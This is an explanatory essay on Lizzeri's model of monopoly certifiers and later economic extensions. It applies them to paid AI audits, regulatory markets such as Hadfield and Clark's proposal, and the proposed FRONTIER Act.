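# Lizzeri's theory of certification intermediaries and the market for AI audits

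## Lizzeri's model of a monopoly certifier

A certifier is a third party that tests a seller's product and decides what to tell buyers about the result. Credit rating agencies do this for bonds, and safety laboratories do it for electrical goods. The seller often pays for the test. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, a 1999 article by the economist Alessandro Lizzeri, gives the standard account of what a certifier would publish if it cared only about the fees it could collect from the firms it tests. It shows that in a class of markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing "only whether quality is above some minimal standard". The certifier can capture a large share of the gains from trade while telling buyers very little. The result matters for artificial intelligence because AI developers may buy audits of their own systems on similar terms, though that application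 is an inference and not part of Lizzeri's article.

### Why silence counts against a seller

Quality, in this literature, means what a product is worth to a buyer. Only the seller knows it, and buyers cannot rely on the seller's claims, because the owner of a bad product would make the same claims as the owner of a good one. Stahl and Strausz (2017) say that such a market has limited transparency, meaning that sellers have private information that they cannot credibly share. Buyers can then offer only what the average product is worth, which is too little for good products and too much for bad ones.

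Suppose that sellers could prove their quality at no cost, and that quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If every seller stays silent, buyers offer the average, 1/2, so any seller above 1/2 does better by proving their quality. Once those sellers do so, the silent ones average 1/4, and sellers between 1/4 and 1/2 now gain from proof as well. The average among the silent then falls to 1/8, and the process repeats until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from proof. Economists call this unravelling. Ali, Haghpanah and colleagues (2022), in *How to Sell Hard Information*, trace it to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981. In the general version, a seller who has private information and can prove it for free will always disclose it in equilibrium, that is, when each side's behaviour is a best response to the other's. Unravelling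 is weaker if disclosure is costly or if the seller might have no evidence to show.

A sole certifier can stop unravelling because it controls the only proof of quality. It sets both the price of that proof and how precise it is. If the certificate does not distinguish a product worth 0.9 from one worth 0.4, the better seller cannot show that its product is worth more. Buyers still suspect sellers who show no certificate, so the certifier can charge sellers for a way to avoid that suspicion.

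### The game and its assumptions

The parties move in this order:

1. The seller learns the quality of its product.
2. The certifier announces a fee and a disclosure rule, meaning a published policy on which test results lead to which public statement. The fee is flat: it does not depend on the result.
3. The seller decides whether to pay. If it pays, the certifier runs the test and publishes whatever the rule prescribes.
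4. Buyers see the certificate, or see that there is none, and bid what they expect the product to be worth.

Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*, justify the last step by imagining two identical buyers who bid against each other. Their bidding pushes the price up to the expected value, so buyers break even on average whatever the certifier does, and only the certifier and the sellers compete over the money.

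The model's results depend heavily on several assumptions. There is one certifier, and the seller has no other way to signal its quality. The test is free to run and never errs. The seller already knows what the test will find, so applying carries no risk. The seller also cannot hide a bad result, which, as Ali and colleagues note, in effect lets buyers observe who took the test. Bond issuers, by contrast, can obtain a preliminary rating and quietly drop it.

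The certifier can also commit to following the rule it announces. It may withhold information, but it never lies. Quality is fixed before the game starts, so certification cannot prompt anyone to build a better product. Buyers are risk neutral, meaning they care about average value and not about the spread around it. Finally, nobody outside the transaction gains or loses from the sale, so the welfare conclusions below hold only for a product whose failures hurt no one except its buyer.

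### When every product is worth selling

A simple example shows where the result comes from, using illustrative numbers that are not from Lizzeri's article. Quality is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a seller gets no value from an unsold product.

With no certifier, every seller sells at 1/2. Every product goes to a buyer who values it at least as much as the seller did, so all gains from trade are realized. Sellers collect all of these gains, which average 1/2 per product.

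Suppose next that a certifier enters and publishes exact scores for a fee *f*. A seller of quality *q* who pays ends up with *q* − *f*. Let *x* be the lowest quality at which a seller bothers to apply. Uncertified products then average *x*/2, and the seller at *x* is indifferent between paying and not paying:

*x* − *f* = *x*/2, so *x* = 2*f*.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014), in *Coarse Grades*, derive the same threshold for a seller who bears a fixed cost of applying. At a fee of *f*, a share 1 − 2*f* of sellers pays, and the certifier earns *f*(1 − 2*f*) per product in the market. The certifier earns the most at a fee of 1/4, when the top half of sellers apply and its profit is 1/8 per product.

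The certifier can earn much more with a pass/fail certificate, which reveals only whether quality is above a cutoff *c*. Products that pass have an average quality of (1 + *c*)/2, and products without a certificate have an average quality of *c*/2. Certified products therefore sell for 1/2 more, whatever the cutoff, and the certifier can charge that 1/2 as its fee. A lower cutoff brings in more customers at the same fee, so the certifier's profit, (1 − *c*)/2, rises as the cutoff falls. In the limit, every product passes and the certifier earns 1/2 per product, four times what it earned from exact scores.

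Sellers pay for a certificate that every applicant receives because buyers assume a seller without one has the worst product and offer it nothing. The owner of a product worth 0.9 pays 1/2 for the certificate, sells at 1/2 and is left with zero. It would have kept 1/2 in a market without a certifier, and 0.9 if it could prove its quality for free. But it can't get either outcome by refusing the certificate on its own, because buyers would then offer it a price of 0.

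If every seller buys a certificate, buyers never meet an uncertified seller, so they have no experience to support the belief that such a seller is the worst. Pollrich and Strausz justify the belief as the limit of cases in which buyers do have that experience. If the cutoff in the example is 0.01, one seller in a hundred goes uncertified, those sellers' products really are worth almost nothing, and the certifier still earns 0.495. Harbaugh and Rasmusen describe the profit-maximising scheme in the same way. All but the very worst sellers pass, and each pays for fear that buyers will otherwise group it with the few that did not pass.

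Evans and Park (2016), in *Third-Party Sale of Information*, report that Lizzeri's game has a unique equilibrium, in which every seller pays. But taking a fee of 1/2 and an empty certificate on their own, the arithmetic also permits an outcome in which buyers infer nothing from a missing certificate and no seller pays. This possibility matters a good deal in later models.

The certifier's entire 1/2 is rent, meaning income above what it takes to get the service supplied, because the test costs nothing. The certifier need not even run the test. Without the certifier, every product would still have sold at the same price and to the same buyers. Quesada and Peyrache (2003) extend the model in *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission* and conclude more generally that, with risk-neutral buyers, the certifier cannot increase the total surplus. Corrao, in work on certifiers that rely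 on what firms report about themselves, calls Lizzeri's finding the "parasitic certifier result", which is a fair name for this first example.

### When some products should not be sold

The name fits less well once some products harm their buyers. Suppose quality is now equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. A product of negative quality does its buyer more harm than good, so it would be best left unsold. But the seller still gets no value from keeping it and would sell it at any positive price.

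The average product is worth 0, so without a certifier buyers offer 0. Sellers of good products cannot get a price that reflects their products' value, and the market produces no gain.

Take a pass/fail certificate with cutoff *c*. Products that pass average (1 + *c*)/2. Uncertified products are worth less than nothing on average, so nobody buys them, and the certifier can charge successful sellers the full price of their product. A share (1 − *c*)/2 of sellers passes. Profit is the product of the two:

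(1 + *c*)/2 × (1 − *c*)/2 = (1 − *c*²)/4.

The certifier's income is highest at *c* = 0. A stricter standard would turn away paying sellers, and a laxer one would let in products that lower the price of every certificate. So a certifier that cares only about its own income sets the same standard a benevolent planner would, passing products that help their buyers and failing products that harm them. Half of all sellers pass and each of them pays 1/2, so the certifier earns 1/4 per product in the market. This is the entire gain from trade, which the certifier both creates and keeps.

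Revealing exact scores would have reduced total welfare. With a flat fee *f* and full disclosure, only sellers with quality above *f* apply. The certifier's profit is *f*(1 − *f*)/2, which is highest when the fee is 1/2. At that fee, products worth between 0 and 1/2 stay off the market, although buyers would benefit from them.

| Range of quality | What the certifier publishes | Fee | Share of sellers certified | Certifier's profit | Sellers' income after fees | Total gain from trade |
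|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | No certifier | – | – | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 to 1 | Exact score | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| 0 to 1 | Only that the seller paid | 1/2 | All | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| −1 to 1 | No certifier | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| −1 to 1 | Exact score | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 3/16 |
| −1 to 1 | Pass or fail at 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The two examples also explain why economists summarise Lizzeri's model differently. In his abstract, Lizzeri describes a minimal standard. Evans and Park write that the certifier reveals only that the seller has paid, and Weksler writes that it announces only that a firm hired it. These summaries describe the same policy in different markets. The certifier sets the cutoff at the quality where trade becomes worthwhile. If every product is worth selling, the cutoff is the lowest quality in the range, and a pass tells buyers nothing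 new.

The certifier's profit depends heavily on what a seller can do with an unsold product. Pollrich and Strausz give the average of *q* − *r* as a general ceiling on that profit, where *q* is the product's worth to the buyer and *r* is the least the seller can secure without the certifier. In both examples above, *r* is zero for every seller. According to Pollrich and Strausz, Lizzeri also considers sellers who value their own product at its quality minus a constant, which changes the ceiling considerably.

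Suppose again that quality runs from 0 to 1, and let the constant be 1/4. Without a certifier, buyers offer 1/4 and only the worse half of products sells, as in the market for "lemons" that George Akerlof described in 1970. An empty certificate would not bring all the other sellers back, because certified products would sell for 1/2 and the owner of a product with quality above 3/4 would rather keep it. The certifier therefore has to tell buyers more. By the formula, its maximum profit is 7/32, and Pollrich and Strausz prove that it can still collect this with a flat fee. But it must leave each seller with exactly its fallback. For any seller with quality above 1/4, this means the expected sale price must be 1/32 below the product's true quality, and prices can follow quality that closely only if the certifier discloses a good deal.

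Lizzeri's phrase "a class of environments" is a real restriction. Pollrich and Strausz quote a more careful statement from the body of his article, that the certifier reveals "only the minimal amount necessary to induce efficient trading behavior in the market". That minimum can range from nothing to nearly everything. The certifier's best policy is to reveal almost nothing when good and bad products are equally useless to their sellers if unsold.

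### Concealing and lying

Buyers are not deceived, because they know the certifier's rule and how little a pass means, and they pay accordingly. In the first example, one buyer may pay 1/2 for a product worth 0.1 while another pays 1/2 for a product worth 0.9, and neither was misinformed about the odds. The commitment assumption prevents the certifier from lying by passing a product that failed, but it allows the certifier to conceal information by publishing a true statement that reveals little.

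The assumption matters more in some examples than in others. When everyone who pays gets the certificate, the certifier has nothing to lie about. *Opacity and honest certification (2013)* draws the same conclusion about capture, where a certifier serves the firms it checks instead of the people who rely on it. Lizzeri's result still holds when capture is possible, because sellers have no reason to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing.

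When the certifier has to screen out harmful products, it can gain by secretly breaking its announced rule. It earns 1/2 from each seller that passes. If it passed a seller with a product worth −0.3, it would earn another 1/2, because buyers who trusted the rule would go on paying the old price. If it passed everyone, the average certified product would be worth 0, and once buyers understood this, the certificate would be worth 0 too. Lizzeri's certifier follows its rule only because the model requires it to. A real certifier would need another reason, such as a reputation to protect or a penalty to fear.

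Under a flat fee, telling buyers almost nothing is profitable only if the certifier can also commit not to tell them more. In the first example, after every seller has paid 1/2 for an empty certificate, the owner of a product worth 0.9 would pay up to 0.4 more to have its exact score published. If the certifier sold such upgrades, the sellers left with the plain certificate would be worse on average, its price would drop, and the next-best sellers would want upgrades too. Unravelling would start again, and sellers who foresaw this would not pay 1/2 for the plain certificate. A fee that rose with the score would avoid this problem, because the certifier could publish everything and charge each seller what publication was worth to that seller.

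### What competition can do

Lizzeri also states in the abstract that competition among certifiers "can lead to full information revelation". The first example shows how. Suppose two certifiers publish exact scores and charge nothing, so every seller can get a price equal to its true quality. If one certifier switched to a coarse certificate with a positive fee, the sellers holding it would get a price equal to their average quality. At least one of them must be at or above that average, and after paying the fee it would be left with less than its product is worth. That seller would switch to the free exact score, and the same reasoning then applies to the sellers who remain. No coarse certificate can therefore attract paying customers, and neither certifier has a reason to change its policy.

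The argument fails if there is only one certifier, because no rival then offers a free exact score. It also requires that buyers trust both certifiers equally and that the second can test as well as the first.

Later writers sometimes drop the word "can", which means only that an outcome with full revelation exists. There may be other outcomes in which rival certifiers tell buyers less.

Even where competition leads to full disclosure, the total gain from trade in the two main examples is the same as under the monopolist, 1/2 in the first and 1/4 in the second. Under competition, sellers keep the money and buyers know what they are buying. This knowledge has no further use in the model, because buyers were already breaking even on average and no one else was affected.

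## How later models change the result

Lizzeri's model assumes that the certifier charges a flat fee and never lies, that sellers already know the quality of their products, and that nobody can improve those products. Under these assumptions, the certifier reveals almost nothing. Economists have since relaxed each of them, and they find that the certifier usually still earns a large income but often reveals more about quality.

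### Paying by result

Suppose a product is worth either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the seller knows which. A certifier whose fee can depend on the result publishes the exact value and charges nothing for a certificate of 0 and 1 for a certificate of 1. The seller of a product worth 1 pays 1 for the certificate, sells the product for 1 and keeps nothing. The certifier earns 1/2 per product on average. It would earn the same by charging every seller a flat 1/2 for a certificate that reveals nothing. The certifier therefore takes the whole surplus whether buyers learn the product's exact value or nothing about it.

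Pollrich and Strausz prove a general version of this equivalence. A certifier that cannot charge better sellers more can group them with worse ones under shared certificates, so that all of them are willing to pay the same fee. With only two qualities, it would not need to group them, because a flat fee of 1 for an exact certificate would also earn 1/2, all from good sellers. But if a third of products are worth 0, a third 1/2 and a third 1, the best flat fee for exact certificates earns only 1/3, while an empty certificate still earns 1/2. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, therefore attribute the uniqueness of Lizzeri's uninformative outcome to his assumption that the certifier cannot set a separate price for each certificate.

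After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, regulators argued that fees tied to the outcome of a rating had encouraged credit rating agencies to inflate their ratings. The Cuomo reform and the Franken amendment to the Dodd–Frank Act both required fixed fees paid up front, though legislators later removed the amendment to allow a longer review. But if certifiers are honest, banning outcome-based fees leaves their profits and the volume of trade unchanged and makes the market less transparent.

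The conclusion changes if a certifier can lie. Under result-based fees, a certifier that finds a product worthless is paid 1 if it reports that the product is good and nothing if it tells the truth. Under a flat fee, it has already been paid, so it gains from lying only if the seller offers a bribe or future business. Pollrich and Strausz leave dishonesty out of their model, so their theorem is a poor defence of the fees that the regulators attacked.

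### When nobody buys a certificate

If buyers infer nothing from a missing certificate, no seller will pay for a certificate that reveals nothing, so the certifier earns nothing from offering one. Harbaugh and Rasmusen describe a harsher case, which they set aside as degenerate, in which buyers would take an unexpected certificate as a bad sign.

Neither outcome is an equilibrium of Lizzeri's own game. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) describes his certifier as revealing almost no information, which differs slightly from none. If a test favours good products even a little, good sellers have more to gain from it than bad ones, so buyers have reason to treat an unexpected certificate as a sign of a good product.

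Ali and colleagues ask how much a certifier is guaranteed to earn, even in the equilibrium that is worst for it. They assume that the seller does not know its quality beforehand, can take the test in secret and can hide the result. The certifier's income depends on this secrecy. If an uninformed seller played Lizzeri's original game, where buyers see who takes the test, it could openly decline the test, sell at the average price and leave the certifier with nothing.

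In the earlier example, where the product is worth 0 or 1, the certifier might sell an exact test for 1/2. If buyers expect sellers to test, they pay nothing for a product without a result, and the seller is willing to pay the full 1/2 for the test. If buyers expect no testing, they pay 1/2 for a product without a result. A secret test then gains the seller only 1/4 on average, since half the time the product turns out to be good and its price rises from 1/2 to 1. The certifier can therefore earn either 1/2 or 0 from the same fee, depending on what buyers expect. A fee just below 1/4 makes the secret test worthwhile even when buyers expect no testing, so the certifier can guarantee itself up to 1/4 with an exact test.

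A noisy test raises the certifier's guaranteed income. Suppose the test is free and the fee for disclosing its result is just under 1/2. If the test is exact, sellers disclose only good results, and the certifier again earns 1/4. If the test also gives an intermediate score of 3/4 to one in nine worthless products and three in nine good ones, sellers pay to disclose that score too, and the certifier's income rises to about 0.28. Giving the 3/4 score more often would reduce the guarantee, because buyers would think better of undisclosed products and sellers could then keep a 3/4 to themselves. The best single test gives most worthless products a score of 0, spreads the remaining scores continuously between 1/2 and 1, and earns the certifier ½(1 − 1/*e*), or about 0.32. The certifier then collects nearly two-thirds of the surplus, even though its information has no social value.

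Haghpanah and colleagues show that the case for noise depends on selling all the evidence in a single report. In their example, a plot of land is worth 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, and a single exact report guarantees an engineer revenue of 3/16. Suppose the land is worth 0 only if it has sinkholes and is also poorly compacted, each with probability 1/2. The engineer can then sell a separate report on each problem for just under 1/8 and guarantee almost 1/4 in total. If buyers expect the landowner to have only one report, or none, the landowner gains by secretly buying another, so the engineer sells both.

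Using more and smaller pieces raises the guarantee further. For the product that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, the limit is ½ ln 2, or about 0.35, which is more than the best noisy test guarantees. Any sequence of tests that reaches this limit also reveals the product's value completely. But Haghpanah and colleagues report that in a contemporaneous model by Kremer, Lichtig and Schreiber, the certifier gets the same guarantee with tests that reveal nothing. A certifier's income is therefore a poor indicator of how much it tells buyers.

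In the models above, better information changes a product's price but not the quantity sold. In *Informative Certification*, Celik and Strausz (2026) let information affect the quantity sold, which gives it social value. The seller only partly knows the product's quality. The certifier can get the seller to reveal what it knows and can also run tests that produce information no one had before.

In the running example, a seller believes its product is high quality with probability *θ*, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If buyers share that estimate, the sale generates a surplus of *θ*². A certifier that sells a certificate with no test results at a single price earns 1/4. It can earn 1/3 by offering several such certificates that differ only in price. Each seller's choice is public, so by paying *θ*² a seller shows buyers how confident it is. Testing every product exactly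 would raise the total surplus to 1/2, but the certifier would have to provide those tests for free to attract the least confident sellers.

Confident sellers value informative tests most. If the certifier offered such a test cheaply to doubtful sellers, confident sellers would want it too, and the certifier would have to leave them some money to keep them from taking that offer. Celik and Strausz prove that the certifier's best menu reveals everything sellers know but leaves at least some products incompletely tested. In the running example, the certifier runs no real tests.

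### Certificates that change quality

In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) let the seller choose the product's quality instead of fixing it in advance. They find that a certifier increases quality and efficiency, though quality stays below the level sellers would choose if buyers could observe it. The certifier can reach its best outcome with many disclosure rules, including full, partial and noisy disclosure.

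*Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) models a producer that chooses an effort level *e* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its product is worth 1 instead of 0. For illustration, let effort cost *e*²/2. Without a certifier, good and bad products sell at the same price, so the producer makes no effort and its product is worthless. If buyers could see quality for free, the producer would choose *e* = 1.

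If a certifier publishes exact results for a fee *f*, only owners of good products buy a certificate. A good product is then worth 1 − *f* to its producer, so the producer chooses *e* = 1 − *f*. The certifier earns *f*(1 − *f*) per product on average, which is highest at a fee of 1/2. At that fee, half of all products are good, the certifier collects 1/4 per product, and total surplus is 3/8 instead of the possible 1/2, because the fee acts as a tax on success. A certificate that revealed nothing would earn nothing in this model, since producers would have no reason to make good products.

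Coarse certificates can still be useful. Zapechelnyuk's *Optimal Quality Certification* (2020) shows that, under standard assumptions, simple systems such as pass/fail rules are optimal when certification also has to encourage firms to make better products. According to Haghpanah and colleagues, the certifier in that model aims to maximize consumers' benefit, so the result is a recommendation for a public-minded certifier, not a prediction about a profit-seeking one.

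A pass mark can lead to higher quality than an exact score. In a separate example, suppose a producer can reach quality *q* for certain at a cost of *q*²/2, and certification is free. With exact scores, it stops at *q* = 1 because any further improvement costs more than it adds to the price. With a pass mark of 1.8, it can spend 1.62 to pass and sell at 1.8, or fall short and earn nothing, so it chooses to pass. The extra quality is wasteful if only the buyer and seller matter, but it may be worth having if bad products also hurt other people. The result depends on the level of the pass mark, since a mark that every product already clears would induce no effort.

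### Voluntary tests and minimum standards

In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model, the certifier aims to make buyers' estimates of quality as accurate as possible, not to make a profit. Sellers decide whether to apply, and applying takes time and trouble. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the application cost is 0.4. If the certifier reports exact scores, only sellers with quality above 0.8 apply, because a middling seller gains too little from a middling score. With a pass mark of 1/2, all sellers in the upper half apply. Buyers' average squared error falls from about 0.043 to about 0.021, even though a pass is less precise than an exact score.

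An "honors" scheme, which gives a plain pass to products between 0.4 and 0.8 and exact scores to those above, cuts the error further, to about 0.011. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that the most informative scheme is always either pass/fail or an honors scheme. A coarse certificate is therefore weak evidence that a certifier is protecting its income.

If a government can compel every seller to take the test, the certifier no longer needs coarse grades to attract applicants and can publish exact results. Environmental labels fit this pattern. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary labels from rich countries, and only 5 of these gave exact or finely divided grades, while all five of the mandatory labels did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected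 cost. The comparison does not isolate the effect of compulsion, because governments may be more willing to mandate labels where quality is easy to measure.

The price of certification creates a similar problem. In Asseyer and Weksler (2024), *Certification Design with Common Values*, sellers do not at first know the quality of their product, and the better it is, the less willing they are to sell it. A profit-maximising certifier chooses a precise test and sets a fee that only some sellers pay. A regulator that controls the test but not the fee can get more information to buyers by making the test less precise, because the certifier then lowers its fee and more sellers buy the test. But trade takes place in this model whatever buyers know, so the added information does not by itself raise welfare.

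Sellers who choose their own test also tend to pick pass/fail certificates. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who start out uninformed and can generate costly evidence about their assets. In equilibrium, the test and disclosure policy minimise the value of an asset without a disclosed result. A social planner would set a higher standard than these sellers do, which would improve information and trade and save on testing costs. A monopoly certifier also sets a higher standard, but it does so to maximise revenue, and fewer sellers take the test, so there can be too little testing even when the standard is demanding.

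### Bribes, audit shopping and who pays

If nothing else enforces honesty, it has to be profitable for the certifier. In a 2005 model by Strausz, which Stolper summarises, buyers discover every inflated certificate after the purchase, and a certifier caught inflating goes out of business. The certifier stays honest only if it values future profits enough and charges high prices. The market in this model is also a natural monopoly.

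In the two-type example, a certifier that publishes exact results and charges good sellers 1 earns an average of 1/2 a year if one seller comes to market each year. The owner of a worthless product would pay up to 1 for a false certificate, so lying once brings in two years' income but costs the certifier all its future income. If competition cut the fee to 1/4, the same bribe would be worth eight years' income, and the certifier would need far more patience to refuse it. If two certifiers shared the market at the old fee, the bribe would be worth four years' income to each. Competition can force honest certifiers to disclose everything, but it may also make them more likely to take bribes.

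Coarse disclosure is another defence against capture. A producer pays a bribe for the difference in value between two certificates, so a certifier can shrink the bribe by making its certificates more alike. A certificate that reveals nothing removes the temptation entirely, but it gives producers no reason to invest. Pollrich and Wagner model both effects and find that a very patient certifier can publish everything, while a moderately patient one can stay honest only by disclosing less precisely. They warn that a ban on coarse certificates could make the market fail where certifiers have little future profit to protect.

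Audit shopping, in which a firm chooses the auditor most likely to pass it, can leave buyers with inflated certificates even when every auditor is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp modelled the practice for credit ratings in 2009. In their model, issuers can obtain several ratings and publish the most favourable, and investors do not allow for this selection. Errors in honest ratings are then enough to produce inflation.

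Suppose that half of all products are good and that each audit independently gives the wrong result one time in ten. If a firm can hire only one auditor, 90% of the products that pass are good. If it can hire two and show buyers any pass it gets, the figure falls to 84%, and with five auditors it falls to 71%. Buyers who know that firms shop for a pass lower their bids accordingly, while those who don't account for it overpay. Lizzeri's model excludes such shopping because its tests never err and sellers cannot hide a result. In this example, a rule that made firms disclose every audit they commissioned would let buyers correct for the shopping.

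A common proposal is to make buyers pay for certification instead of sellers. Stahl and Strausz compare the two arrangements, assuming the certifier always tells the truth, and favor seller payment. When sellers pay, only those with good products buy certificates, so buyers also learn from a missing certificate. When buyers pay, they learn from a missing certificate only that nobody ordered a test, so a seller with a bad product can charge a high price and hope the buyer does not check.

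Their formulas can be illustrated with a market in which one product in three is good. A good product is worth 4 and costs 2.4 to make, while a bad one is worth 1 and costs nothing. If sellers pay, the certifier charges 1.6, every product sells and buyers learn every product's quality. If buyers pay, the certifier charges 0.75. Half of the sellers with bad products then ask the same price as sellers with good ones, and buyers who see that price test 60% of the time. The certifier prefers this even mix because buyers pay most for a test when they think good and bad are equally likely. Even so, it earns only 0.3 per product, compared with about 0.53 when sellers pay, and a fifth of the products go unsold.

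Buyer payment can be better than seller payment if a subsidised certifier charges buyers less than its costs, as consumer organisations may do. Buyers can then discourage bad sellers with only occasional tests, which saves on testing. Stahl and Strausz deliberately leave capture out of their model, and conclude that switching to buyer payment makes sense only if capture is significantly worse when sellers pay. Their model covers voluntary certification, so it does not show who should pay for a legally required test.

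| Assumption in Lizzeri's model | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The fee is flat | The fee depends on the result | Full disclosure can earn the same profit, but a dishonest certifier gains from inflated results |
| The seller knows its quality and buyers see who takes the test | The seller is uninformed and can test in secret | The certifier can guarantee itself part of the surplus, with a noisy test or with full disclosure in pieces |
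| Information does not affect how much is sold | It does, and the seller has only partial knowledge | The seller's knowledge comes out, but the certifier supplies too little new test data |
| Quality is fixed | Producers can improve it | Certification raises quality, but not to the full-information level |
| The certifier maximises profit | It wants to inform buyers, and applying is costly | Coarse grades attract more applicants, while compulsion permits exact ones |
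| The certifier chooses the test | Sellers choose it | Pass/fail tests dominate, with a lower standard than a planner would set |
| The certifier never lies | Sellers can bribe it | Honesty requires patience and high fees, and coarse certificates reduce bribes |
| One certifier runs a test that never errs | Firms can shop among fallible auditors | Published passes overstate quality unless buyers allow for shopping |
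| The seller pays | The buyer pays | Transparency falls if certifiers are honest, though subsidised certifiers can be an exception |

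## Regulatory markets and other designs for AI audits

In most of the models above, sellers decide whether to buy a certificate and the certifier decides what to publish. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose to settle both by law. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, an AI developer that such a law would regulate. They posted the first version in December 2019. They argue from regulatory theory, not certification models, so applying Lizzeri's model to their proposal is an inference.

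### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark start from two weaknesses in current AI governance. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn their goals into technical requirements, and they act more slowly than the technology changes. Industry standards bodies have the technical skill, but voters cannot hold them to account for choices about fairness or acceptable risk.

In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcomes, either as a metric, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, develop ways to achieve those outcomes and apply for a licence. The government then requires every developer in the field to buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator.

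Besides certifying its clients, a private regulator could write rules for them, monitor their systems with its own software and, if the government authorises it, collect fines. Developers could switch regulators, and would compare them on cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators would not compete on how well they achieve public goals, because their licences would require all of them to achieve certain outcomes. The government can suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator that does not.

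Their most detailed example concerns red teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The aim is to keep people from using advanced AI models to create biological weapons. The government would first announce a date by which developers must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group would then judge license applicants by the general principle that their tests must justify high confidence that state-of-the-art attacks cannot get a model to help non-state groups produce certain toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and add more specific requirements or metrics over time.

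The proposal is harder to apply to this example than to self-driving cars. Crashes are common enough that a government could compare the accident rates of two regulators' clients, but biological attacks are so rare that a careless red-teaming company might go decades without a visible failure. The experts would have to judge the company's methods instead of its results, which takes much of the technical skill that governments are assumed to lack.

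### Harm to people outside the sale

When some products are harmful, Lizzeri's certifier sets the socially best cutoff only because sales do not affect outsiders. Suppose, as an illustration, that quality again runs from −1 to 1 and that each AI system deployed also does 0.4 of harm to outsiders, such as the victims of a cyberattack. A system is then worth deploying only if it is worth at least 0.4 to its buyer. But buyers do not pay to prevent harm to outsiders, so the certifier's most profitable cutoff is still 0. Half of all systems pass, and 40% of those do more harm than good.

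If the government enforced a cutoff of 0.4, 30% of systems would pass and the certifier would collect a fee of 0.7 for each. Its profit per system in the market would fall from 0.25 to 0.21, while the total gain, after subtracting the harm to outsiders, would rise from 0.05 to 0.09. If buyers would notice a lower standard and pay less for certified systems, the expected penalty for laxity has to exceed 0.04. If the certifier could secretly lower its cutoff to 0, buyers would keep paying 0.7 and its profit would rise by 0.14, so the expected penalty would have to exceed 0.14.

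Competition makes the temptation worse, as it does with bribes. If one batch of systems comes to market each year, the monopolist's secret gain of 0.14 equals about eight months of honest income. Suppose instead that three certifiers charge the same fixed fee and split the market equally, so that each honestly certifies 10% of all systems. If one lowers its cutoff to 0, it can also certify the 20% of systems between 0 and 0.4, which its rivals reject. Its business triples, so it gains two years of honest income. The threat of losing a licence must therefore be much stronger in a competitive market, even though competition lowers fees and may encourage better tests, as Hadfield and Clark intend.

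### Who checks the private regulators

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that the market could fail in several ways. If only two or three companies build a given type of AI, they may not provide enough business for several regulators. One regulator could come to dominate, switching could cost too much, or regulators could collude. Hadfield and Clark suggest antitrust enforcement, limits on market share and rules that make switching easier.

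They also acknowledge the risk of capture, since private regulators that want AI companies' business might help those companies cheat on the government's goals. They say governments must therefore monitor results and credibly threaten the regulators' licences. They think this could be easier than direct regulation, because a government might oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and competing regulators would have reason to expose each other's cheating. The numbers are much less favourable for the most advanced models, because only a handful of companies build them and the government could end up with as many regulators to oversee as developers.

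They see the core risk as governments not investing in oversight at all, and cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of Boeing as warnings. They also describe the opposite danger, that after a serious accident legislators will dictate technical details and undermine the private regulators' authority.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies how governments should reward private regulators in a regulatory market. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which more successful strategies spread through a population. Its main result is a warning against bounties, which regulators receive only when they catch unsafe behaviour. AI companies learn to adjust their behaviour to how hard regulators look, which discourages regulators from investing in better methods. A regulator whose clients all behave safely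 would also earn no bounties. The paper recommends that governments reward a regulator unless they find that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. This gives regulators a steady income that they can lose, but it works only if the government can discover what they missed.

### Where Lizzeri's model fits badly

Lizzeri's certifier sets its price, and sellers can only accept or refuse. A few large AI developers could have much more bargaining power. If six developers divided their business equally among three auditors, each developer would supply half of its auditor's income. A developer could then push the fee down towards the cost of the audit, leaving the auditor little or no rent. But an auditor that could lose half its income over one critical report would have a strong reason to soften it, which makes the assumption that the certifier never lies especially doubtful.

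Developers may also not know how safe their own models are. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. In Lizzeri's model, buyers learn from the test something the seller already knew. An AI audit might reveal a danger that nobody had noticed, so a developer might prefer not to look. The later models with uninformed sellers describe this situation better, though they usually let the seller refuse the test. A legal duty to buy an audit removes that option, but the developer can still press for a narrow audit that is unlikely to find anything.

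### Laws, bills and pledges

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely resembles Hadfield and Clark's proposal. The bill would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This requirement would apply to companies that have trained a model above a set computing threshold and that, over three years, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

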